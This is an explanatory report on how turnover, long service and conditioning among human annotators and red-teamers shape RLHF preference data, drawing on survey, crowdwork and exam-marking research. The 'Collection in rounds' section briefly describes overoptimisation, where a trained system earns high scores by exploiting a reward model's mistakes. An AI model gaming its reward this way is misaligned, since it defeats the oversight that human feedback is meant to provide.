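# How Turnover and Long Service in Evaluator Pools Affect AI Oversight

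## How people's judgments train and test AI systems

AI companies pay people to judge their systems' output. Some compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the company trains its system to give more answers like the ones they picked. Others try to make the system fail so that engineers can fix the faults they find. The people doing this work at a given time make up the company's evaluator pool. The pool changes as members gain experience, some leave, and new people replace them.

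When a company compares two rounds of judging, a change in the results may come from the model or from the people judging it. Suppose annotators (the people who label, rate or compare outputs) prefer a model's answers to those of a fixed reference system 73 percent of the time in March and 62 percent of the time in June. Engineers retrained the model in between, so it may have become worse. But the annotators from March may instead have grown harder to please, or half of them may have left in April and been replaced by people who like the model less. The company should look at its retraining in the first case and at its annotators in the other two, but it can't tell from the 62 percent figure alone which case it is in.

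### From one comparison to a trained model

Engineers usually train AI systems on such choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they use where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the intuition behind the method is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

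In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a study of AI systems that write research reports, 16 annotators saw a query and two reports side by side, labelled only "Report 1" and "Report 2". They had to choose one, with no option to call a tie, and type their main reason. The researchers trained only on the choices and kept the reasons for audits. Each annotator first practised on 20 pairs for which the researchers had already agreed on the right answers. The guidelines named four qualities to consider but gave them no weights, because the researchers wanted to capture how people trade one quality against another. If long service affects judgment, this weighing is an obvious place for the effect to appear, since an annotator can follow the same guidelines for a year and slowly come to weigh the four qualities differently.

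Other interfaces ask annotators to rate their preference on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, that forces the annotator to favor one answer. Engineers usually keep only which answer won, so if an annotator's ratings shift from "much better" to "slightly better", the training data doesn't show the change until the annotator starts to prefer the other answer.

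From many such choices the engineers train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people will prefer. It gives every answer a single number, r, and the standard way to link those numbers to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reference system's answer, B, has a reward of 0 and the new model's answer, A, has a reward of 1, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time, which is the March figure. The June figure of 62 percent corresponds to a difference of about 0.5, so the model's reward has fallen by about half.

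The reward gap could have halved without any change in the model. If the remaining annotators still choose A 73 percent of the time, and newcomers, now half the pool, choose it 51 percent of the time, the average is 62 percent. Untrained newcomers who are close to guessing choose each answer about half the time, which pulls the gap towards zero just as a difference in taste would, so the 51 percent does not prove that the newcomers dislike A.

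The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding ten to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so a raw score from one reward model cannot be meaningfully compared with a raw score from its successor. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, therefore standardise rewards before comparing two reward models. In the example, the fixed reference system serves the same purpose by setting the zero point.

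In the last stage, the system being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to raise its scores. A penalty limits how far the system moves from its starting point. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 of these training steps in each round of their experiments. No annotator looks at the answers during those steps, so the reward model keeps applying whatever standard the pool used when it made its choices, including any quirks of the people in the pool at the time.

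Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the use of human feedback rests on assumptions that engineers rarely check: that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that averaging over people who disagree recovers the true signal. Working with two datasets of human feedback, they removed the annotators whose answers were least consistent. The majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Ordinary turnover does not select people by consistency, so these figures do not estimate its effect, but they do show that labels can depend heavily on who is in the pool. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, and are concerned about contested judgments, such as whether an answer is politically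 neutral or harmful.

### Collection in rounds

One round of comparisons is seldom enough. As training proceeds, the system's answers become less like the ones the annotators saw, and the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. The system can then earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call overoptimisation. The common remedy is iterated collection, in which annotators compare answers from the newest version of the system, engineers retrain the reward model and then the system, and the cycle repeats. Meta's account of its Llama 2 model, which Lambert cites, lists 14 such stages.

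Lambert also describes a typical purchase. Most companies buy comparisons from a vendor that organises the annotators. A small contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks with a delivery each week. Buyer and vendor use the first weeks to narrow down what they want, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than later ones for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the model improve.

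By week five, therefore, the annotators have had more practice, the buyer has clarified the task, and the answers may come from a better model. A company cannot separate the effects of these changes just by plotting its labels against time, and the problem gets worse over longer periods. Someone who joined for the first version of a system and stayed until the fifth has judged thousands more answers than a newcomer, and has also watched the answers improve, which may by itself raise the standard that person expects.

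Research on iterated collection has mostly not had to account for annotator turnover. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and found that the reward model came closer to the true standard with each one, though the gains diminished after the third. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than training on the latest round alone. The "true standard" was a large fixed model standing in for the human annotators, which was a sensible way to isolate overoptimisation but excluded the effects of staffing changes. With real people, pooling every round means mixing the choices of annotators who left long ago with those of their replacements. More data would still help, but the simulation can't show whether it would help as much.

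### Tenure, turnover, conditioning and drift

Tenure is how long, or for how many tasks, a person has served in the pool. Turnover is people leaving the pool and others joining it. A company could measure both from its payroll or task logs without looking at any labels.

Conditioning is a change, good or bad, in a person's judgments caused by earlier evaluation work. The idea comes from survey research, where panel conditioning means that people answer differently because they have been surveyed before. Drift is a change over time in the label that the pool would give the same item. Lambert uses the word more loosely in *Lecture 8*, a lecture on preference data, where he applies it to individuals and notes that their preferences "drift during and after labeling".

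A pool's average label can drift even if no annotator changes their mind, for example when a third of the staff leaves and the newcomers are stricter. The average can also stay constant while every annotator grows more lenient with each month of service, provided new people arrive at a steady rate that keeps the mix of new and long-serving staff the same. Stable averages are therefore weak evidence that long service has no effect. Comparing newcomers with veterans on the same day is also inconclusive, since the two groups may have differed from the start. Survey researchers call any gap between such groups rotation-group bias, whatever its cause.

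### The red-teamer's different job

A red-teamer tries to make a model fail so that developers can fix the failure. Companies treat this as separate from other evaluation work. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document released with those models, lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as tasks for outside workers.

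Annotators' choices matter through their average, which has to mean the same thing from month to month, but a red-teamer's discovery can matter on its own. If one tester in fifty gets a model to give dangerous instructions, the model has that weakness, and a colleague can replay the conversation to confirm it. The finding remains valid when staff change, though turnover may well change which weaknesses testers look for. When a red team reports fewer failures than last quarter, the model may be safer, or veterans may be repeating attacks that engineers have already blocked, or new recruits may not yet know how to find weaknesses. Borderline cases also require consistent judgment, as annotation does, because somebody has to decide whether a doubtful answer counts as a failure.

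Tenure is also harder to measure for expert red-teamers, because their work can come in bursts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that the company held no expert red-teaming sessions on chemical and biological risks for that model because the model did not advance the frontier of capability. An expert a company calls in only for its most capable models could have years of service but very few sessions.

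### What the companies publish

OpenAI once gave a fairly full account of how it chose annotators. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They also tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). This test screened candidates before hiring, so it doesn't show what happens to agreement after a year of work. OpenAI also published the labelling instructions but later deleted them. Lambert recovered a copy.

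Current accounts give less detail. Anthropic's September document is more than two hundred pages long and has one paragraph on its crowd workers, covering their tasks, fair pay and safe working conditions. It doesn't give the size of the pool, how long people stay or how many leave. The June document has almost the same paragraph. Readers learned about OpenAI's "AI trainers" from a 404 Media investigation in September. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) compares these trainers to the thousands of raters Google uses to check its search results. Meta's Llama 2 report described those 14 stages, but according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process and, as of 2026, knows of no open model whose makers have released all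 their human preference data along with the methods behind it. The balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is also unknown.

Outside pressure has not filled the gap. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Some of that fall may be due to the scoring, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the items and made several of them stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent. More relevant here, the items on new human-made data cover the main sources, the instructions, the workers' pay and location, and labour protections, but not tenure or turnover. A company could score full marks on those items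 and still leave outsiders unable to tell whether its June annotators were the same people as its March ones.

### Four positions

Because so little is on record, people debating how to staff a pool rely heavily on evidence from other kinds of judging, such as surveys, exam marking and inspection. Four positions recur.

The argument against long service is that the work changes how evaluators judge. Someone who has compared ten thousand answers may skim, rely on habit, or stop noticing a fault that every answer shares, and so judge less and less like the people who will use the system. On this view, a company should limit how long evaluators serve.

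People who favour experienced evaluators also accept that evaluators change over time, but they see the change as learning. Newcomers misread guidelines and miss errors that experienced evaluators catch, so a company that rotates people out will keep getting beginners' mistakes. They argue that the company should keep its best evaluators and retrain them when their judgments get worse.

A third view is that the danger comes from replacing annotators. The reward model learns whatever standard the current pool applies, so heavy turnover can change that standard even if the new annotators are as good as the old ones. How often this happens depends on who the workers are and why they leave, which the buyer of the data may not control.

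The remaining proposal is to have AI models do much of the judging. A fixed model has no fatigue or turnover, and it can re-judge last year's answers by the same standard. But that standard often comes from earlier human labels, and when a company upgrades its AI judge, the effect is the same as replacing every evaluator at once.

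## The case that long service changes evaluators' judgment

A company hires annotators to stand in for the people who will use its system, but few users will read its answers the way annotators do. An annotator who compares 60 pairs of answers a day makes 10,000 comparisons in about eight months, and nearly all of the answers may come from versions of one model. Even a conscientious annotator who reads that much of one model's prose will start to recognise its habits, and may then judge them differently from a user seeing them for the first time.

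Such changes may well go in the same direction across a pool, because its members read the same model's outputs, follow the same guidelines and answer to the same reviewers. Changes in different directions would do little harm, since they would partly cancel out when engineers combine the choices. But a company that checks quality by comparing annotators with one another can't detect a change they all share, so that change passes into the reward model.

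The argument depends on the claim that people's judgment changes when they make the same kind of judgment repeatedly. Survey researchers have worried about a version of this, called panel conditioning, since at least 1940. Their findings apply only partly to annotators, because they study people who answer questions about their own lives and opinions, but they have tested the claim far more often than AI researchers have.

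### Why answering questions might change the answers

Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff (2020), in *Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies*, start from a standard account of how people answer survey questions, in which a person works out what the question means, recalls relevant information, forms a judgment and picks a response. Earlier interviews could affect any of these steps.

Questions prompt reflection. Someone who has answered questions about pensions may then read about them and have a firmer opinion by the next interview. Respondents also learn the questionnaire and its rules, so they better understand what each question is meant to measure and may say "don't know" less often. Both changes could easily improve the data.

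Other kinds of learning make answers less accurate. If saying "yes" to a question about clothes shopping leads to six more questions about clothes, a respondent who remembers this may say "no" next time. Burgard and colleagues cite evidence that people do this, and that some report fewer friends to avoid questions about each one. Respondents also get tired and settle for an answer that will do, which survey researchers call satisficing. They agree with statements regardless of their content, pick the first option, give the same answer all the way down a grid (straightlining), or rush through without reading (speeding).

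Respondents can also become more or less honest over repeated interviews. Those who have come to trust the interviewer may admit to unflattering opinions, but in studies of drug use, some young people denied in later interviews what they had admitted in earlier ones.

So the theory predicts a change but not its direction. *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2023) points out that repeated questions might bore people into taking more shortcuts, or become so easy that people need fewer. An average effect close to zero could therefore mean either that nothing changed or that opposite changes cancelled out.

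### What panel studies found

Burgard and colleagues combined 154 comparisons of experienced and new respondents from 19 reports. They chose sensitive questions because they expected conditioning to be strongest there. The average effects were all very small and none was statistically significant, although a few individual reports showed medium to strong effects, some in each direction.

People who had given more interviews did not show a stronger effect, which counts against the idea that conditioning builds up with service. But in about half of the comparisons, the "experienced" group had given only one earlier interview, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a hundredth. Effects were weaker when more time had passed between interviews, which is less reassuring for AI companies because annotators may return to the same task every day.

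The type of question may also matter. *Moderators of Panel Conditioning in Sensitive Questions* (Burgard, Kasten and Bosnjak, 2019) reports interim results from a wider analysis of 346 effects. It found more conditioning on knowledge questions than on other types, presumably because people can look up or remember an answer. But NORC, an American survey organisation, reports no significant effect of length of service on questions about political knowledge.

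Averages over many surveys can hide what happens to very experienced respondents, so long-running panels are more useful. The GESIS Panel questions a random sample of the German population several times a year. In *Panel Conditioning in a Mixed-Mode Probability Panel*, Kraemer, Koßmann and colleagues compared 3,273 of its experienced members with 1,447 new recruits in late 2016. The experienced members seemed to have learned from practice, since they answered faster and said "don't know" less often. But more of them also sped through the questionnaire, apparently to save effort.

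A later analysis of three groups of GESIS members produced somewhat different results. In *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study* (2023), Kraemer, Silber and colleagues found that speeding was 6.0 percentage points more common among highly experienced members than among those with little experience. The highly experienced were also more likely to refuse sensitive questions. Yet they needed less time even after adjusting for speeding, which the researchers count as a benefit. The earlier difference in "don't know" answers did not appear, and the groups did not differ in straightlining, choosing first or middle options, or dodging follow-up questions.

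Okubo (2026) shows in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* that comparing long-serving members with new recruits is not enough to separate conditioning from selective drop-out, where the people who leave differ from those who stay. The same uncertainty applies to the US labour force survey, in which the measured unemployment rate depends partly on how many interviews people have already given.

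In a six-wave experiment, Kraemer and colleagues randomly assigned members of a German online panel to receive certain questions in every wave or only in the last. They measured shortcuts by varying the wording and order of the answer options. In the first wave, 78 percent of respondents said that the state should be responsible for providing housing when that option came first, and 50 percent when it came last. These shortcuts appeared in every wave, but did not consistently grow or shrink as people saw the questions again. Whether people were surveyed every month or every three months made no difference either.

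The Austrian AUTNES panel covers a much longer period of service, though without random assignment. By its 23rd wave, some members had taken part in every wave and others had only just joined. Partheymüller, Kritzinger and Wagner (2025), in *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, checked seven measures of answer quality and found a link with length of service for only one. Each extra wave was associated with a 0.3 percentage point lower chance of failing an attention check, or about 6.6 points between a newcomer and someone with 22 more waves. Veterans may be more attentive, or they may have learned to recognize attention checks. The second possibility is a concern for any AI company that relies on the same trick questions for years. The other measures, including straightlining and speeding, showed no significant link, even though several of them were based on a set of immigration questions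 asked in 18 of the 23 waves.

The clearest sign that repeated questioning can change people's answers comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021) describes how Pew randomly split its panel after a survey about news, inviting 10,855 people to six more surveys on the subject and leaving out the other 1,000. Pew then asked both groups some of the original questions again. In the group it had questioned more, 50 percent said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 57 percent in the other group.

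Amaya and colleagues think the lower figure is probably more accurate. They see no good reason why surveys should put people off the news, and people tend to exaggerate habits that make them look good. They concede that the frequently surveyed group might just have been tired. Nobody can be sure without a record of how closely people followed the news. The problem is worse in annotation, because a company that sees its veterans' preferences change usually has no correct answers it can use to check whether they have got better or worse.

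### How far this carries over to annotators

Taken at face value, the survey evidence weakens the argument against long service, because conditioning is usually small, often undetectable, and sometimes helpful. But there are reasons to expect more of it among annotators. Pew's longest-serving panelists had taken an average of 58 surveys in about six years, and an annotator may make that many comparisons in a day. Amaya and colleagues also argue that a survey is unlikely to change well-entrenched beliefs, such as what a person thinks about God, but few people have entrenched beliefs about the details of a chatbot's answer, such as whether it should begin by restating the question.

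Other differences favour the annotators. Companies train them, review their work and can stop using those who get careless, while polling organisations can't do these things to the same extent. Some extra carelessness would also do little damage by itself. If an additional 6 percent of veterans rushed, as among the GESIS members, and everyone who rushed chose at random, a model that careful annotators preferred 73 percent of the time would be preferred 71.6 percent of the time. Random choices weaken the signal but don't change which answers it favours. Long service would do serious harm only if annotators' tastes changed in a shared direction.

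### Accepting a model's habits, or tiring of them

Familiarity could make evaluators either more or less tolerant of a model's habits. For example, a new annotator may be irritated by a model that ends every answer by offering further help, and mark it down. After a thousand answers, the same annotator may no longer notice the offer because it seems like a normal part of an answer.

Comparing answers in pairs could speed this up. When both answers end with the same offer, it can't help annotators choose between them, so they get a lot of practice ignoring it. They may keep ignoring it when engineers test whether people prefer answers without it. The pool would then report no preference even if new users had a strong one.

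An annotator who has read a thousand offers of help may instead come to hate them. This fits survey researchers' idea of reflection, in which people who have had to think about a feature repeatedly form a stronger view of it. A veteran might then mark down a response for a phrase that most users would hardly notice.

An experiment on vocabulary gives a hint of this. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) studied why chatbots overuse certain words. They gave thousands of medical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama model to continue, one from before training that included human feedback and one from after it. They then looked for words that the later version used more. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. Next, they generated many versions of further abstracts and made 30 pairs, nearly all matched for length, in which one version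 had many of the favoured words and the other had few.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often find annotators, and asked which version they preferred. They threw out the answers of 187 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 choices. People picked the version with more of the favoured words 52.4 percent of the time. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and a reward model trained on enough such comparisons could learn it.

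People chose the wordier version in only 46.6 percent of the pairs where it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 percent of the other pairs. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 54.5 percent corresponds to a reward difference of about +0.18 and 46.6 percent to about −0.14. A reward model would learn to favour the wordier version when it lacks "nuanced" and to avoid it when it contains the word.

Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to readers as a sign of AI writing, as "delve" does. If so, people can go from liking a model's vocabulary to disliking it once they notice it, and annotators have more chances than most people to notice. But the experiment did not vary how much AI text people had read or compare newcomers with veterans. Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only afterwards, and they say it needs more data. Readers may just find "nuanced" an empty word in a medical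 abstract. Sensitisation, a growing reaction to something people meet repeatedly, is therefore only a reasonable guess.

Even if annotators become sensitised, their judgments don't necessarily get worse. People who use a chatbot every day may also tire of the same words, in which case a veteran annotator's dislike could predict those users' reactions better than a newcomer's approval.

### Learning what reviewers approve

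Annotators can learn which answers get their work accepted, just as survey respondents can learn which answers save them time. The buyer of the data may discard poor batches, and the vendor's reviewers may send back choices they disagree with. An annotator who has had several choices sent back after picking the shorter response will probably start picking the longer one, whichever they think is better.

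Evaluators' agreement with the reviewers rises month after month, which looks like progress on a manager's chart. It is progress if the reviewers know what users want, or if the task has a right answer that newcomers tend to miss. But if the reviewers simply like long answers, the longest-serving evaluators will have picked up that preference most strongly, and the company will have paid hundreds of people to reproduce a few reviewers' opinions.

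People probably learn such lessons more strongly when they gain more from them. Amaya and colleagues thought it unlikely that Pew's panelists were gaming the survey, since their answers rarely affected its length. Task design can remove the temptation in annotation too. The annotators who compared research reports in the DeepResearch study had to type a reason whichever report they chose, so neither choice saved them any work. If an interface required a written reason only for "much better", annotators would soon learn to click "slightly better".

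Evaluators can develop some shortcuts without a reviewer's influence. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Long-serving evaluators have had more time to find such cues, and they have a stronger motive to use them if they are paid by the item. A shared cue biases every choice in the same direction, so collecting more labels does not average out the bias the way it averages out random clicking.

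### Strain from distressing material

Some annotators spend their days on conversations about suicide, abuse or violence. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that lasting strain leads these annotators to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, and put off practical advice. The paper presents this hypothesis and a way to audit models for signs of it, but does not report a measured effect.

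The reasoning starts with a simple average. Let p₀ be the probability that annotators prefer a comforting answer under normal conditions, f the share of labels that come from strained annotators, and δ the change in preference that strain causes. The pool as a whole then prefers the answer with probability

p = p₀ + f × δ

If a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's share of the labels in an evenly matched pair rises from 50 to 53 percent. This adds about 0.12 to its reward relative to the other answer's. Training can then magnify the effect. In theory, full training multiplies the system's odds of giving the comforting answer over the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point. If λ is 0.1, for example, the odds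 are multiplied by about 3.3.

More labels would not remove the 3-point shift, because it is an average change and not random error. Shared working conditions would also make the shift hard to measure. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 annotators working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Nobody has measured that correlation among annotators, and the values for f and δ are also illustrative.

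The evidence that the work is distressing comes mainly from content moderation, where people screen violent and abusive material. Strain might affect preference data if the same workers alternate between moderating content and comparing answers, or if the conversations they compare are themselves upsetting. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say public sources don't show how often either happens.

Their audit would give a model 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measure how quickly and how strongly its answers validate the user's feelings. If strain has shaped the model, they expect the comforting style to appear mostly in response to distress. But the audit could find this pattern without showing its cause, because a company might also have trained its model to be warm in those conversations. They acknowledge this and say that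 tracing the pattern to annotators would require data on individual annotators or a controlled experiment.

One of their five predictions bears directly on tenure. They expect annotators to prefer unconditional validation more as their total exposure to such content increases. Even if that is right, months of service would be a poor measure of the risk. A recruit who spends the first two weeks on conversations about self-harm may be under more strain than someone who has compared recipes for three years, so a company would do better to limit distressing work than length of employment.

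Outsiders can't test the prediction because they usually lack records of what each annotator has read, for how long and with what breaks. Neither Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk nor Juzek and Ward report any study that randomly varied how much of one model's output annotators saw, or followed the same annotators as their exposure grew. An AI company could run such a study with its own task logs, and some may have done so without publishing the results.

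## The case that experience improves evaluators

People who want to keep experienced evaluators argue that judging an AI system's answers is a skill. A newcomer has to learn the guidelines, the hard cases that the guidelines don't settle, and the mistakes that models typically make, such as citing a source that doesn't support the claim. As models improve, their remaining faults become harder to spot, so the skill should become more valuable. A company that replaces trained evaluators on a schedule loses that skill and has to pay to train new people.

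Frequent rotation also increases the share of labels that learners produce. Suppose a new annotator needs two weeks to become competent. Learners then produce a quarter of the labels if annotators stay for eight weeks, but only about 4 percent if they stay for a year. Learners' mistakes won't average out if they all misread the same guideline.

This argument supports long service only to the extent that evaluators keep improving at what the company needs.

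### What annotators learned in a month

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether annotation is itself a form of training. In the study, 25 people looked for attempts to influence teenagers in 1,021 AI-generated dialogues. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists) and fifteen were non-experts (adolescents, parents and teachers). They marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, each dialogue contained. They also described in their own words the influencer's intentions, the other person's reactions and the possible consequences.

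Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues in one week, about 174 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. Together, they labelled 150 dialogues twice, with five annotators per dialogue.

Annotators used almost the same number of technique labels in both rounds, 1,821 and 1,816, but often not the same labels. On average, they kept about 65 percent of a technique's original labels. They kept about 75 percent of their "show disappointment" labels but only 40.8 percent of their "liking" labels, which they often replaced with "labeling", a more specific technique. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the annotators had learned to tell similar techniques apart.

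The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator's first and last labels agreed at 0.442 on average. Agreement between different annotators rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, an increase that was not statistically significant.

The gains were mostly among the experts. Agreement between them rose from 0.383 to 0.405, and the average number of consequences they listed per dialogue rose from 2.28 to 3.27 by the last round. The non-experts' figures hardly changed. Both groups became more confident, and the average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes. If this pattern holds generally, a company gains more by keeping experts than by keeping everyone.

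Models given the later labels also performed slightly better. The researchers gave the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 30 labelled dialogues as examples and asked it to label the dialogues from the main round. Its score was the number of techniques chosen by both the model and a majority of annotators, divided by the number chosen by either. The model scored 0.5214 with examples from the first round and 0.5363 with examples from the last. With three examples instead of 30, the difference was only 0.0011. A small Llama model scored 0.2684 when trained on the first set of labels and 0.2753 when trained on the last. When the researchers counted a technique as present if two of the five annotators had marked it, instead of three, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

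One weakness of this test was that the "correct" answers were the same annotators' labels from the main round. The researchers held a calibration session after the first round to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings, so only the first labels came before it. If the session had moved everyone to a different standard that was no more accurate, the final labels would still have predicted the main ones better than the first ones did. The session used no dialogues as examples, which makes it less likely to have influenced particular judgments, but it could still have changed how annotators understood the task.

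The study also did not include people who read the 30 dialogues twice without doing the work in between. People may notice more in a dialogue the second time they read it, so some of the extra detail could come from rereading rather than practice.

All five annotators the researchers interviewed said they had become more critical of AI-generated text, and unrealistic dialogues provoked negative feelings. A more critical attitude is useful if it helps people spot manipulation, but it resembles the sensitisation that might make veteran annotators dislike a chatbot's phrasing more than its users do. One interviewee had also noticed recurring cues, such as brand names, that made dialogues easier to classify. Relying on such cues could fail on dialogues from another source.

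At about six minutes each, 204 dialogues take roughly 20 hours, which a full-time annotator would complete in the first week. The study therefore covers only early learning. It supports giving newcomers time to learn, but it can't show whether a second year of service makes evaluators any better.

### How often people change their answers anyway

The loss of 35 percent of the original labels may not all reflect learning, because people change many of their answers even without weeks of practice in between. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 crowd workers labelled 50 items in each of four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They gave the same answer 74.2 percent of the time. The experiment used items chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones.

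People who compare chatbot answers are no more consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and returned three days later to judge 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68.0 percent of the time overall, 73.9 percent when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better".

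None of this requires a change in taste. Suppose a person picks answer A with probability p every time, regardless of any earlier choice. Leaving ties aside, the chance that two choices match is

p² + (1 − p)²

Someone with a fixed preference for A who picks it four times out of five would make the same choice twice 68 percent of the time (0.64 for picking A both times plus 0.04 for picking the alternative both times). These participants were equally consistent on average.

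Much of this inconsistency averages out in a large pool. In *Quality assessment of expert answers to lay questions about cystic fibrosis*, raters graded the same medical answers twice. Individual raters gave the same grade both times for 48 to 76 percent of the answers, but the grade based on the group's average stayed the same for 84 percent.

*Consistency is Key* describes two earlier studies in which people agreed with themselves less as the time between their answers grew. Li and colleagues (2010) compared intervals of one week, two weeks and one month in a task that involved matching words with their translations, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared intervals from a few minutes to a few days for ratings on a scale. Random inconsistency should be as common after a day as after a month, so it would not explain the decline. Some of the decline may be due to forgetting, since people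 who remember an earlier answer can repeat it. The rest could be a real change in their standards, but falling self-agreement alone does not show how much of the decline comes from such a change.

An evaluator's consistency depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one specialist corrected the grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents, in which many phrases recur. Weeks or months later, with no record of the earlier decisions, the specialist gave repeated words the same part of speech 99.30 percent of the time. The paper treats this as an upper limit because consistency is easiest on repeated phrases.

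Interpretation is less stable. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, followed one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The new labels followed much the same sequence as the old ones, but shifted by one step. A single reader's labels can therefore change systematically, and averaging that reader's work would not remove the change.

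Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is usually a matter of interpretation. The annotators in the social influence study would probably have changed many labels even if they had learned nothing. The better evidence of learning is that their labels shifted from vague techniques to specific ones, but without an independent correct answer, even that could be a new shared habit.

### The crowd workers who stayed

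A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found that experienced workers were reliable but had not become more accurate. It covered nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Over three to nine months, workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers.

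The researchers focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks. Between the start and end of their service, average accuracy fell from 97.9 to 96.6 percent for descriptions and from 88.4 to 87.5 percent for questions and answers, but rose from 88.1 to 89.0 percent for checking. The checkers also became about 25 percent faster. Workers' wording became slightly more repetitive, and about 7 percent of those writing descriptions relied on stock phrases that would suit almost any picture.

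These results suggest that long service makes people neither careless nor more accurate. Hata and colleagues conclude that extra experience made workers faster but did not improve the quality of their work. Their best evidence for retention is that differences in accuracy between workers persisted. A worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy at the end of service with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when every worker was assumed to be average. So a company that has found accurate people has a reason to keep them even if they never improve.

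A company that rotates its evaluators may also struggle to replace them. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) recruited annotators in several rounds to label paraphrases. People who joined later passed fewer quality checks during training and took longer. The researchers couldn't explain why, and they recruited everyone at once for later studies. If this is common, new recruits would be weaker as well as less practised.

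Self-selection limits what the Mechanical Turk data can show about long service. In an experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues randomly varied the accuracy required for payment and whether workers could see their score. People who knew they needed only 70 percent still averaged about 94 percent, which suggests they were not doing the minimum. But of the 267 workers who could see a 96 percent requirement, 200 stopped once their score fell below it. Workers who could not meet the standard mostly left instead of changing how they worked.

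The long-serving workers were therefore people the task suited. Hata and colleagues followed individuals from start to finish, so they did not mistake the departure of weak workers for improvement. But they could not observe how the people who left would have performed if they had stayed. Only 657 of the 2,674 people who wrote image descriptions reached 100 tasks. An annotator who depends on a full-time contract may find it harder to quit when bored or tired, and may keep working as the quality of their work falls.

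The researchers also measured accuracy by whether a majority of other workers approved. This was a sound measure for pictures. When the researchers sent 15,000 items to new workers six months later, the majority verdict was the same 99.3 percent of the time. People can check what is in a picture by looking at it, but annotators have no such fact to check when they decide whether a chatbot is too apologetic.

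### Exam markers

Exam marking is closer to the work of judging written answers, and exam boards often have expert marks to compare with each marker's scores. Evidence from marking applies best to annotators who follow a detailed rubric. It applies less well to those who choose the answer they prefer, because markers are supposed to put their own preferences aside.

Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, studied how experience affected the marking of an English essay. According to *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), novices, experienced markers and team leaders had similar overall accuracy, which changed in similar ways over time. Individual markers' accuracy still varied considerably.

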